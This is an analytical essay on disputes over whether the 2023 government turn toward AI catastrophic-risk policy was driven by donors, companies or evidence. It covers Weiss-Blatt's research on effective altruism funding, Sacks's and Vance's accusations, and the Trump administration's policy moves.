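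Weiss-Blatt went further in two long newsletter articles on an "AI Panic Campaign". According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, she argued that safety groups were testing messages to push politicians towards severe restrictions. Keith Teare, an entrepreneur whom she had quoted in April calling the pause letter elitist, devoted an issue of his newsletter to her findings. The host of the podcast Keen On America was more doubtful, though after talking to her he conceded that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd".

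By the time Techdirt published *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* on 22 December, Weiss-Blatt was presenting donors as the main cause of the panic. She still begins with the press: Microsoft's Bing chatbot unsettles a New York Times columnist, editors compete for frightening headlines, and two open letters win wide coverage. But she says that the campaigners had a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" behind them, and that EA funders had given it half a billion dollars since 2014. By her recap of 2024, her estimate of the funding had more than tripled. In that recap she called the campaign a "top-down movement" and named Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried as its main funders.

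The role of the AI companies in Weiss-Blatt's account changed over time. In April 2023 she described Altman as spreading fear to sell his product. In December she wrote that "EA-backed 'AI x-risk' took over the AI industry", which makes the companies sound more like victims, and a year later she cited Altman's complaint about European regulation as a sign of the damage. Both accounts may be partly true. If Altman frightened people to attract investors, that supports the interest claim, and he didn't need Moskovitz's money to do it. The later account supports the money claim. She doesn't explain in either recap how the two fit together.

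### From grant lists to a single campaign

Weiss-Blatt's method is simple and, up to a point, easy to check, because she starts from the grants that EA funders publish on their own websites and from public databases that compile them. She keeps the grants meant to reduce existential risk and leaves out work on issues such as privacy or jobs. She then maps the recipients, hundreds of organisations by 2024, and compares their funding with their public statements and their access to politicians. She infers a single "influence campaign" from the pattern.

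Reporters with no obvious stake in her argument confirm much of its factual basis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Their money created a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

The last step of Weiss-Blatt's argument is the weak one. In her 2024 recap, she repeatedly quotes an alarming remark, adds "Next thing you know", and reports that the speaker has reached a legislature. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute predicts that humans will soon be gone, then addresses the Senate's AI Insight Forum. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, doubts that humanity will survive the century, then speaks to the House of Lords, where he proposes a global "kill switch" for AI.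 These appearances happened, but she doesn't show who arranged them or what officials did afterwards. Neither the US nor the UK government built a kill switch, and Andreessen attended the same session of the forum as Tegmark.

Her own evidence also shows more disagreement than one would expect from a single campaign. Several groups wanted limits on models that took more than a certain number of calculations to train. She lists a threshold of 10^23 from the Center for AI Safety, 10^24 from Leahy and 10^25 from the Future of Life Institute. The highest is a hundred times the lowest, and the choice between them would have determined whether Meta could release its Llama 2 model. She treats the figures as a series of failed prophecies, but they suggest at least as strongly that these were separate organisations that had not agreed on what to ask for.

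The groups warning about AI also had different funders. By Weiss-Blatt's account of 2023, Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the funds of the group behind the extinction statement, while Musk supplied nearly 90% of the funds of the group behind the pause letter. In December 2025 she described Stop AI, whose members had blocked the doors of OpenAI, as a loosely organised grassroots group without rich donors. Stop AI had cursed both her and the Center for AI Safety on social media.

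*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), a Fortune article about Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, who had cited Weiss-Blatt's research, makes the general objection. Eva Roytburg wrote that the hundreds of organizations on Weiss-Blatt's map "share similar language but not necessarily coordination". Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about EA, told her that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggest. Adelstein supports EA, so his view is weak evidence, but the objection doesn't depend on it. People who have read the same books tend to use the same vocabulary, and a donor who believes in a cause will look for people who already believe in it.

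Her best evidence of coordination is the grant to Harris's organisation. She quotes the grant's stated purpose as policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk [existential risk] community", so at least one funder paid to make the campaigners sound more alike. This is stronger evidence than the number of organisations on a map. It doesn't show that the effort worked, or that the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy were following a common plan.

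It is also unclear whom the campaign is supposed to have frightened. In a later issue of her newsletter, which appears in Reletter's directory entry *AI PANIC*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that extinction narratives had "failed to resonate with the public". Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who are researchers at campaigning organisations, agree that such messages have not produced sustained mobilisation. This is compatible with her theory if the donors persuaded experts and officials while most people took little notice, but "panic" would then be a poor word for it by Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria.

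### The advice to keep quiet

In April 2024 Weiss-Blatt moved from the movement's funding to whether it had been honest about its aims. In *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, again for Techdirt, she argued that EA's leaders had cared most about AI from the start, and had used the movement's well-known work on malaria and poverty to attract people who would have been put off by talk of AI. It is her best-documented article because it draws on what EA figures wrote to one another on public forums.

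An early example is from 2011, when a high-school student remarked that a new careers service, later called 80,000 Hours, only ever talked about saving lives. A leader of Giving What We Can, one of the first EA organisations, replied under the name "utilitymonster" that this was exactly right, and that the service should use that language in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the other parts of EA mattered to him only because they drew people towards "the actual plot". In 2015 he said that existential risk could not be the movement's public face, because only "sending money to Africa" immediately struck people as good. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in the movement, wrote that same year that even people like him, who supported AI risk charities, agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

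Many of the same posts appear in a longer work that Weiss-Blatt credits and calls a dissertation, Mollie Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023). It is a University of Antwerp discussion paper that presents early findings from a larger study. Gleiberman, then a PhD student there, had watched EA's online spaces for four years without taking part, and based the paper on 4,836 documents, about a quarter of them from three forums. Gleiberman did not interview members, expecting them to be less candid with a researcher than with each other.

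Gleiberman distinguishes "public-facing" EA from "core" EA and argues that both use the same phrases in different senses. To a general audience, impartiality means that a child far away matters as much as a child nearby, so one should give to the poorest countries. In the core, it means that people matter equally whenever they live, so one should protect the billions who may be born in the future, above all from AI. Someone who accepts the first idea can move to the second without noticing the change. In 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates much of the movement, described its outreach as a funnel, with a wide public at the top and a small, committed group at the bottom.

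The biographical evidence is strong. Toby Ord came up with the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007, while he was a researcher at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Nick Beckstead, who co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, spoke to the press about ending poverty while he was writing a doctoral thesis on the far future. Even the philosopher Peter Singer, whose arguments about poverty inspired many members, apparently thought his younger colleagues' interest in AI was a thought experiment.

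### Dishonesty, belief and influence

These documents show that some influential people recommended a misleading introduction to EA, and some newcomers felt misled. Sam Hilton, who had organised EA groups, wrote in 2020 about an 80,000 Hours careers coach who seemed to have "a hidden agenda" to steer people towards AI.

Weiss-Blatt goes further, saying that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. Her evidence for this is thinner. Neither Yudkowsky nor Alexander founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. Will MacAskill did, and her article cites his 2012 observation that people who start with poverty often come to think existential risk is more important. He was describing how people change their minds and did not recommend tricking them. A 2019 guide she quotes advises members to mention a wide range of causes so that newcomers will not feel tricked.

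Weiss-Blatt also omits parts of Gleiberman's account. She quotes one organiser, Jan Kulveit, complaining that the movement's communications somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church", but cuts his remark that the reasons for focusing on the far future seemed sound. She also leaves out a member Gleiberman quotes, who came to EA for its poverty charities, took several years to accept the case about existential risk, and "never felt duped". And people who gave to the Against Malaria Foundation did pay for malaria nets, whatever EA's founders thought was more important.

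The posts are arguably evidence against insincerity, and nothing in them fits the elite-engineered model of a panic. Someone who manufactures a panic exaggerates in public and is calmer in private. Yudkowsky and Alexander instead spoke freely about AI among people who shared their concern and advised saying less to outsiders, because they feared it would sound strange. Gleiberman, a severe critic of the movement, has "no doubt" that its members sincerely believe they are doing good, but warns that sincere people can still do harm.

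Gleiberman has better evidence on the interest claim. As the movement grew richer, its funders began paying for members' studies, therapy, personal assistants and retreats. The Centre for Effective Altruism bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for just under £15 million, a price Gleiberman confirmed from the land registry after the centre stopped answering questions about it. People who received these benefits had something to lose if the fear of AI faded. But Gleiberman's main finding is that the leaders already cared about AI when the movement was little more than a few students and some online forums, which weakens the claim that the money explains the fear.

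A more recent case is Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving. He joined more than a decade ago to research global public health and was at first a bit sceptical about its work on AI, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Weiss-Blatt could fairly point out that he followed the route she describes, but people who find an argument convincing follow the same route, so it is hard to tell from his career whether he was funnelled or persuaded.

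The connection with governments is weaker still. Most of the posts are about attracting students and donors, and the advice to keep quiet about AI fits poorly with a plan to alarm the public. The priority was also public by 2023. Open Philanthropy had named AI safety as a focus in 2016, and 80,000 Hours had put AI at the top of its published list of the world's problems that same year, so an official could easily have found it. The recruitment strategy may have mattered indirectly, if students who joined to help fund malaria nets ended up advising ministers on AI. Establishing that would require tracing individual careers into government. Weiss-Blatt relies on other journalists' reporting, chiefly Politico's, for evidence of influence on Rishi Sunak's plans and Biden's executive order.

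### The exposés of 2026

By 2026, articles tracing the donors had become a genre, many of them written for the American right. The typical article cites real payments and then adds its own account of their purpose. In July the technology and politics site Pirate Wires (2026) republished an essay from the magazine Compact that objects to EA for giving strangers the same moral claim as one's family and country. The essay predicts that the movement's utopia would mean "dissolving America in the name of humanity". That is a dispute about moral philosophy, and the essay's grant figures don't settle it.

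Two weeks later Pirate Wires (2026) forecast that when OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, their staff will give enormous sums to a few EA-aligned grantmakers. That may well happen, and Smith's interview with Berger also describes a coming boom in philanthropy, but money that arrives after 2026 cannot have caused the 2023 turn. The article also opens by reporting that over 1,200 employees of the two companies had signed a statement urging the White House to slow their employers down, shortly before share sales that could make many of them rich. This fits badly with the interest claim, because it is a strange request from people who are only after money, even if a slowdown that also bound their rivals might cost them little.

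*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, published in The Dossier, a newsletter run by the journalist Jordan Schachtel, is about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives a significant part of its money from Coefficient Giving. The center pays reporters an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports, and it pays the salaries of fellows at outlets such as Bloomberg, NBC News and The Guardian. It says that donors have no say in the journalism, that an independent panel judges applications and that its staff do not see articles before publication. The Dossier concedes that no public memo shows anyone giving reporters orders, but argues that a funder who chooses which stories to pay for will shape coverage over time without needing to edit it.

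That is a reasonable worry, and it applies to any outside funding of journalism. Gleiberman had already found a more pointed example, a Tarbell Fellowship that in 2022 offered early-career journalists $50,000 to write about EA themes. But The Dossier claims that the money buys coverage of AI as "a slow-motion apocalypse" without examining any of the funded articles or comparing them with others in the same newspapers. It says the center encourages reporting on subjects that include safety pledges and corporate wrongdoing. Such reporting could embarrass Anthropic as easily as its competitors, which weakens the suggestion that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic explain the policies he funds.

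The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, produced the most sprawling of these accounts, a report that puts the network's spending in the billions. The blog Pixel Envy, in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, compares the report to a board covered in red string and finds that it is mostly about the political spending of Anthropic and people connected to the company. The New York Post promoted the report with a quotation from the head of Build American AI, who accused the "doomers" of ignoring the race with China. The Post didn't tell readers who funds that group. Build American AI belongs to Leading the Future, a political fund whose contributors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman.

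Anthropic has given $20 million to a rival political group, so the Bull Moose Project is right that companies are fighting over AI policy through proxies. Pixel Envy points out that the report leaves out the project's own part in that fight. Build American AI has also paid to persuade the public. Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that marketing agencies working on its campaign offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's AI progress as a threat to Americans.

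## Vance, Sacks and the Trump administration's version

Andreessen and Weiss-Blatt told their stories from outside government. By the end of 2025, the vice president and the president's chief adviser on AI had adopted parts of those stories. The administration had also revoked Biden's executive order and renamed the federal institute that tested AI models.

### Vance on incumbents

J. D. Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, raised the matter at a Senate hearing on privacy and AI on 11 July 2024, four days before Trump chose him as his running mate. He had been a venture capitalist before entering politics, and Andreessen had invested in his fund. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Hearing on Protecting Americans Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, Vance first warns that more believable chatbots will help predators reach children. He then worries that this "legitimate concern" will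 justify rules that entrench the dominant companies. Chief executives of the larger companies, he says, often come to Congress to "talk about the terrible safety dangers of this new technology" and ask for regulation as quickly as possible. If Congress acts under that pressure, he expects the incumbents to benefit rather than consumers.

This repeats Andreessen's argument about bootleggers but omits the part about Baptists. Vance did not mention campaigners, donors or EA, and he did not say that the dangers were imaginary. Axios (2024) accurately reported the same day that he was sceptical of AI regulation because it would entrench Big Tech, but did not mention the danger he had accepted. His suspicion had some basis, since Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing scheme the year before. Vance put his question to Morgan Reed, the head of a trade group for app developers, who agreed with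 him and later told another senator that licences would go to companies worth trillions of dollars. Reed's group represents small firms but gets much of its money from Apple, so large companies had a stake on both sides of the argument.

Two other Republicans on the committee made claims that Vance had left out. Eric Schmitt of Missouri, who spoke next at the hearing, described "an unholy alliance" between Biden's administration and big tech to crowd out competitors. He also feared that Biden's AI policy was a back door for silencing political opponents. His example was a Federal Communications Commission plan to regulate AI in political advertising, which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Ted Cruz of Texas came closer to the error claim in *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement on AI bills. He said that rich and well-connected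 entrepreneurs "hype up AI inventions as uniquely powerful and dangerous", and that the existential dangers were all theoretical because nobody had seen such damage. Nobody has seen a nuclear war between superpowers either, so the lack of a precedent does little to show that a danger isn't real.

Vance made the same argument as vice president on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the earlier summit. He argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. He added that "when a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", officials should ask whom the rules would help. He also promised a level playing field for "big tech,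 little tech and all other developers", borrowing "little tech" from the label Andreessen and Horowitz had given their political agenda seven months earlier.

Vance gave censorship much more attention in Paris than in his Senate remarks. He complained about European rules on "so-called misinformation", promised that American AI would not become a tool of "authoritarian censorship", and accused hostile governments of using AI to rewrite history and spy on people. He told AI executives who talked about replacing workers that they were missing the point, because AI would never replace human beings. He made no comparable argument about extinction or loss of control. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a friendly opinion piece, quotes his caveat that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". Vance said the Bletchley agenda had the wrong emphasis, but he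 didn't say that anyone had paid for it. His criticism is a judgement about policy and doesn't depend on any of the three claims.

### The order and the institute

Trump promised to cancel Biden's order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed it. At the same rally he promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge to cancel the order, which it called dangerous and said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders on unrelated subjects. In *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*, Grant welcomed the revocation as the start of a policy aimed at China, for which Trump's advisers would now write an action plan.

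Three days later, Trump replaced Biden's order with *Executive Order 14179* (2025), writing that the United States must develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" to keep its lead. A White House fact sheet added that Biden's requirements burdened companies and would stifle innovation. The official reasons were therefore cost, political bias and international competition. None of these documents describes Biden's order as the product of a donors' campaign, or argues that the people who wrote it were wrong about catastrophic risk.

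Sympathetic commentators added the charge of fear. On the day of the Paris speech, the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and Vance's speech the end of a one-month correction. Thierer had joined R Street, a think tank, and the paper's praise for "permissionless innovation" is familiar from his work. But the phrases it quotes as proof of fear, such as "unsafe, ineffective, or biased", come from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, before ChatGPT. The Blueprint dealt with discrimination, privacy and faulty automated decisions in areas such as hiring and health care, so it is poor evidence that a panic about extinction seized the government in 2023. R Street, like Andreessen, treats the people worried about these harms and the people worried about extinction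 as one movement, though they are rival camps.

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that censorship and regulation had for too long operated "under the guise of national security", and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to regulate anyone or block a model's release. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let it test their models under voluntary agreements.

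Much of the work also survived the change of name. Lutnick told the renamed centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to look for back doors and malicious behaviour in foreign models. All of this resembles what governments set out to study in 2023. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 for similar reasons of emphasis, and no minister suggested that the Bletchley summit had been a response to a false alarm.

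### Sacks's accusations

David Sacks added the donors to the administration's version of events. He had been an early executive at PayPal and then a venture capitalist before Trump made him the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, a part-time advisory post. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said that in those narratives the leading model would improve itself, leave the others far behind and quickly become godlike, but that the best models were in fact close in performance.

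That is at least an argument about AI, unlike most of his later statements. It counts against one scenario, in which a single system pulls away from all its rivals. It doesn't show that several companies with similar models will keep control of them, and the worry about self-improvement remains. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to develop the next one.

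On 14 October 2025, Sacks responded to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, that called for "appropriate fear" of systems that their makers do not fully understand. Sacks said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt startups. A few days later he accused the company of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California.

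Amodei answered in a public statement a week after the first post. He said he strongly agreed with Vance's recent remarks about getting the most from AI's helpful uses while limiting the harmful ones, and listed administration policies that Anthropic had supported. He pointed out that startups were among the company's most important customers. He also defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, noting that it exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million.

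The exemption answers the claim about startups well, since a company trying to burden small competitors would hardly want to exempt them. It answers the wider suspicion less well, because a firm may still gain from rules that make its larger rivals do what it already does. Sacks was right that Anthropic had lobbied for state rules. But one company's essays about superintelligence don't explain why state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of them about deepfakes, hiring or health insurance.

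In November Sacks also blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", paid for by EA billionaires, for manufacturing the American public's distrust of AI. His post on X cited Weiss-Blatt's research. Roytburg reported that he called the grants "propaganda money" and compared American opinion with that in China, where people are far more favourable to AI. Open Philanthropy told her that much of its work rests on the belief that science and technology have greatly improved human life. It said that AI could do the same but also posed "unprecedented risks", a view it said leaders across the political spectrum shared, and that it supported nonpartisan work on those risks. This answers the charge that it is hostile to technology but leaves open how much influence the grants had. The following April the organisation, by then called Coefficient Giving, declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer asked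 about similar accusations.

The October and November posts blame different people. If Anthropic was the main cause of the state bills, the donors need not have been, and advertising to the public differs from lobbying in Sacramento. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, which could connect the two accusations: the donors were frightening people to help a company they partly owned. The investment could have given them a new reason to keep spending, but it can't have been why they started, because Open Philanthropy had chosen AI risk as a priority in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

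Sacks next criticized a group on the political right. In 2026 he called Humans First, which campaigns for AI safety, a "censorship power play". He was sharing an article about how the "Effective Altruist machine" had infiltrated conservative politics, by Jordan Schachtel, whose newsletter had attacked the Tarbell Center's grants to journalists. One member of the group, who claimed to be both a political conservative and an effective altruist, called this a misrepresentation. The reply confirms that the group and the movement overlap, which was part of Schachtel's point. But "infiltrated" doesn't describe such a member very well, since a conservative can worry about AI without faking the politics or the worry.

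Sacks had left the czar's post by mid-April 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer called him the former czar and mentioned that he had started his own political fund. He stayed in the president's circle, and in December VandeHei and Allen described him as co-chair of the president's science and technology council, on which Andreessen also sits. His statements after the spring therefore came from an influential adviser who no longer ran the White House's AI policy.

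In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI broadly agreed. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). According to Basu's (2026) summary in *Washington's AI paralysis*, he advised the companies to slow themselves down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, adds that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than a system of official approvals, to discipline the companies.

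This is a fair test of sincerity up to a point. A company that believed its next model might be catastrophic would have strong reasons to stop, even if no law required it. But a company that stops alone gives the lead to competitors who may be less careful, so a sincere executive and a bootlegger could both ask for a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic has done a little of what Sacks suggested. According to VandeHei and Allen, it pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Liability has a different weakness, because a court can make a company pay only after the harm has happened, and only if the company can afford it.

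Amodei published a detailed plan on 30 November 2026. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block training or release. Sacks again called it "regulatory capture", this time arguing that the rules would impose fixed costs that big laboratories could absorb and the makers of small custom models could not. This is the best version of his argument, and he is right about fixed costs in general. Whether it applies here depends on which models a law would cover, and Amodei was writing about the companies at the frontier. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. If a law covered those models too, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

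### What became of the earlier story

Few of these statements are about 2023, so anyone who uses them as evidence about that year has to supply most of the argument. Sacks's charge against Anthropic was about state laws in 2025, his post about the donors was about public opinion that year, and his remarks on Amodei's plan are about a proposal that Congress has not passed. Any of them could be right without explaining why Rishi Sunak called a summit or Biden signed an order. The officials commented directly on the 2023 turn only when they gave their reasons for undoing it, when Vance dismissed the summit's title, and when Sacks endorsed, in March 2026, Andreessen's story about the White House meetings, which took place in 2024.

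The official version also has a different emphasis. Andreessen's 2023 essay had already warned that China might win the AI race and linked AI safety to the policing of speech, but it also argued at length that machines would not want to kill anyone. In the official version, China and censorship have largely replaced that argument. China serves as a reason not to slow down even if the danger is real, and the charge of censorship turns a dispute about risk into one about free speech, on which Republican voters already had firm opinions.

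The accusation of partisan hiring is newer. Sacks has emphasized that members of Biden's AI staff went to work for Anthropic. Some did, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council. Regulators who hope for a job in the industry may go easy on it, so such moves deserve scrutiny. But Kelly and Chhabra both joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025, and showing that the prospect of a job shaped policy in 2023 would require evidence that they expected one then. People who think AI is dangerous might also move from a government safety institute to a company that says the same, without any bargain.

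This version mostly leaves out the sincere believers. Andreessen included them as the "Baptists", but Sacks writes of propaganda and strategy, which suggests the elite-engineered model of a panic. He has not produced evidence that the people spreading the alarm know it is exaggerated, and the private posts that Weiss-Blatt collected are evidence that they believe it. Her complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from deepfakes and bias is also largely missing. It would be hard to use for an administration that treats much of the work on bias as ideology.

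By the autumn of 2026 the main blame had shifted from the donors to the executives. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House advisers saw AI leaders as a political liability, and wrote that the leaders were turning a complicated debate into "an impossible moral panic". Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". If the warnings were a strategy for capturing regulation, it was going badly. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal. The warnings could still have been a strategy that failed, but this is some evidence against the idea that alarm is an easy way to win favourable rules.

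### Testing models while denying the danger

The administration has never had a single view of the danger. In May 2025 Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a forecast in which competing governments and companies lose control of AI. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His answer suggests he didn't think the fear was entirely made up.

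Two months later the White House published its AI Action Plan, with an introduction signed by Sacks and other officials. The plan describes the inner workings of the most capable systems as "poorly understood". Andreessen's firm had told governments in 2023 that this problem was already solved. The plan also says that such systems may soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It recommends research on controlling AI systems and explaining their behaviour, which EA donors had supported for years.

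Trump has been more dismissive. In Ireland in September 2026, he blamed the latest warnings on "a lot of negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Basu pointed out that it was unclear whom he meant, since the warnings were coming from the leaders of America's main AI companies. Sixteen days later, those companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

Republicans are even more divided. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". John Thune had told the July 2024 hearing about his bill for basic safety guardrails, and was now working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, agreed with Sacks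 on whether companies needed a law to slow down, but wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the laboratories to meet about safety as soon as possible.

The administration's conduct in 2026 fits badly with the view that the risk was invented. In June, as Techdirt reported, it had Anthropic switch off two models and OpenAI limit the release of a third. In October officials were angry that Amodei had attended the September gathering with Trump without disclosing incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. "They were hiding the ball," one of them told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, was developing a process for reporting such incidents. At the start of its term, 21 months earlier, the administration had revoked an order that made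 companies report safety test results.

This conduct is consistent with a narrower position, that AI-assisted hacking is a serious danger but extinction is a fantasy. An official who believes this can want incident reports because of hacking alone. Some may also have enjoyed having power over a company they disliked. But anyone who takes the narrower position has to give up part of the complaint about 2023, because governments were worried about hacking then too, and testing and reporting were among the remedies they chose. Still, the officials of 2026 were dealing with much more capable models, after real incidents, so their alarm can't show that Biden's officials had enough evidence when they acted.

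## The opposing accounts: a response to evidence, or a company sales pitch

Defenders of what governments did in 2023 give a simpler account, in which donors hardly matter. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Legislators and their staff could try the chatbot for themselves. Eminent scientists then said publicly that the technology frightened them, and officials took them seriously. Many critics on the left reject this account and agree with Andreessen and Sacks that the fear was manufactured, but they think the AI companies did it, to sell software and to avoid rules about the harm that software was already doing.

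### Officials and scientists

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, shifted his public emphasis from jobs to autonomous AI. At a hearing in May 2023, he read out a sentence Altman had written in 2015 calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal supposed that Altman meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. On 25 July his subcommittee heard from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whose statements appear in the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). By then, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here*, Blumenthal wanted an agency that would develop countermeasures against autonomous AI systems. At a later hearing, transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee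 Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, he went further, warning that AI as smart as people could deceive them and have "a mind of its own" in war.

Chris Murphy, Blumenthal's fellow senator from Connecticut, is a less flattering example. In March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry, and added, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." The claim about ChatGPT was false. It also closely resembled a claim in "The AI Dilemma", the talk by Tristan Harris that Weiss-Blatt attacked, so Murphy may have been reacting to a campaigner's description of the model more than to the model itself. Rishi Sunak was calmer in a speech shortly before the Bletchley summit, describing loss of control as an extreme and unlikely case that nobody needed to lose sleep over.

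The scientists are the strongest part of this account. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Alexander (2026), the blogger who had once advised keeping quiet about AI risk in public, recalls in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that both men began warning people in 2023. Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only after he resigned from Google. But Hinton gave up that job to speak, Bengio worked at a university in Montreal, and neither needed a grant to get a senator's attention.

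LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought his fellow laureates were wrong. Officials could therefore have found an equally distinguished scientist to reassure them, and they had to use some judgement in choosing whom to believe. Alexander also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The survey dates from 2024, so it could not have influenced anyone in 2023, and Weiss-Blatt objects to the funders of the group that ran it. Still, it is reasonable evidence that the worry was common among researchers with no product to sell.

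Donors could still have played a role. Hinton and Bengio signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, but the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, wrote it and collected the signatures. A scientist can form an opinion independently and still reach more people because someone else paid for publicity. But officials had a reason to worry that didn't come from donors, which weakens the strongest version of the claim about donor money. Whether that reason would have been enough on its own depends partly on what came before it.

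### Fear as advertising

The technology columnist Brian Merchant made the case against the companies in the week the pause letter became news. In the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), he asked why the head of a company would keep telling the public how much his own product worried him, as Altman had just done by saying he was "a little bit scared" of it. Merchant argued that fear sold the product. It made ordinary people curious enough to try ChatGPT and, more importantly, could persuade businesses, the customers likely to bring in substantial revenue, that they must buy AI before their competitors did. He cited the historian David Noble, who had found that managers automated factories in the 1970s and 1980s largely because they feared being left behind.

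He also wrote that a company that truly thought its technology was dangerous would not attach it to a search engine that billions of people could use. Altman defended early release as a way for OpenAI to make its mistakes while the stakes were low. That position is coherent, but it was also convenient for a company that hoped to earn $1 billion the following year.

Noble's managers were afraid of their competitors, though, and so are the businesses in Merchant's argument. A firm might well buy software because it expects rivals to cut their wage bills, but the possibility that the software could kill everyone is a much less plausible reason to buy it. Some of Merchant's best evidence is about jobs, including an OpenAI working paper that found about 19% of jobs could have at least half their tasks exposed to language models. Talk of extinction may have added glamour, but he has no evidence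 that it brought in customers.

Two weeks later, Weiss-Blatt quoted Merchant's column approvingly in her Techdirt article on the "doomers" and added that "the paranoia is the marketing". So in the spring of 2023, critics who would later blame different people were making the same argument about Altman. The left-wing critics went on to develop the claim about distraction. An essay in Scientific American complained that company executives had met Biden that summer and made "several toothless voluntary commitments" that hinted at an apocalypse and neglected real harms.

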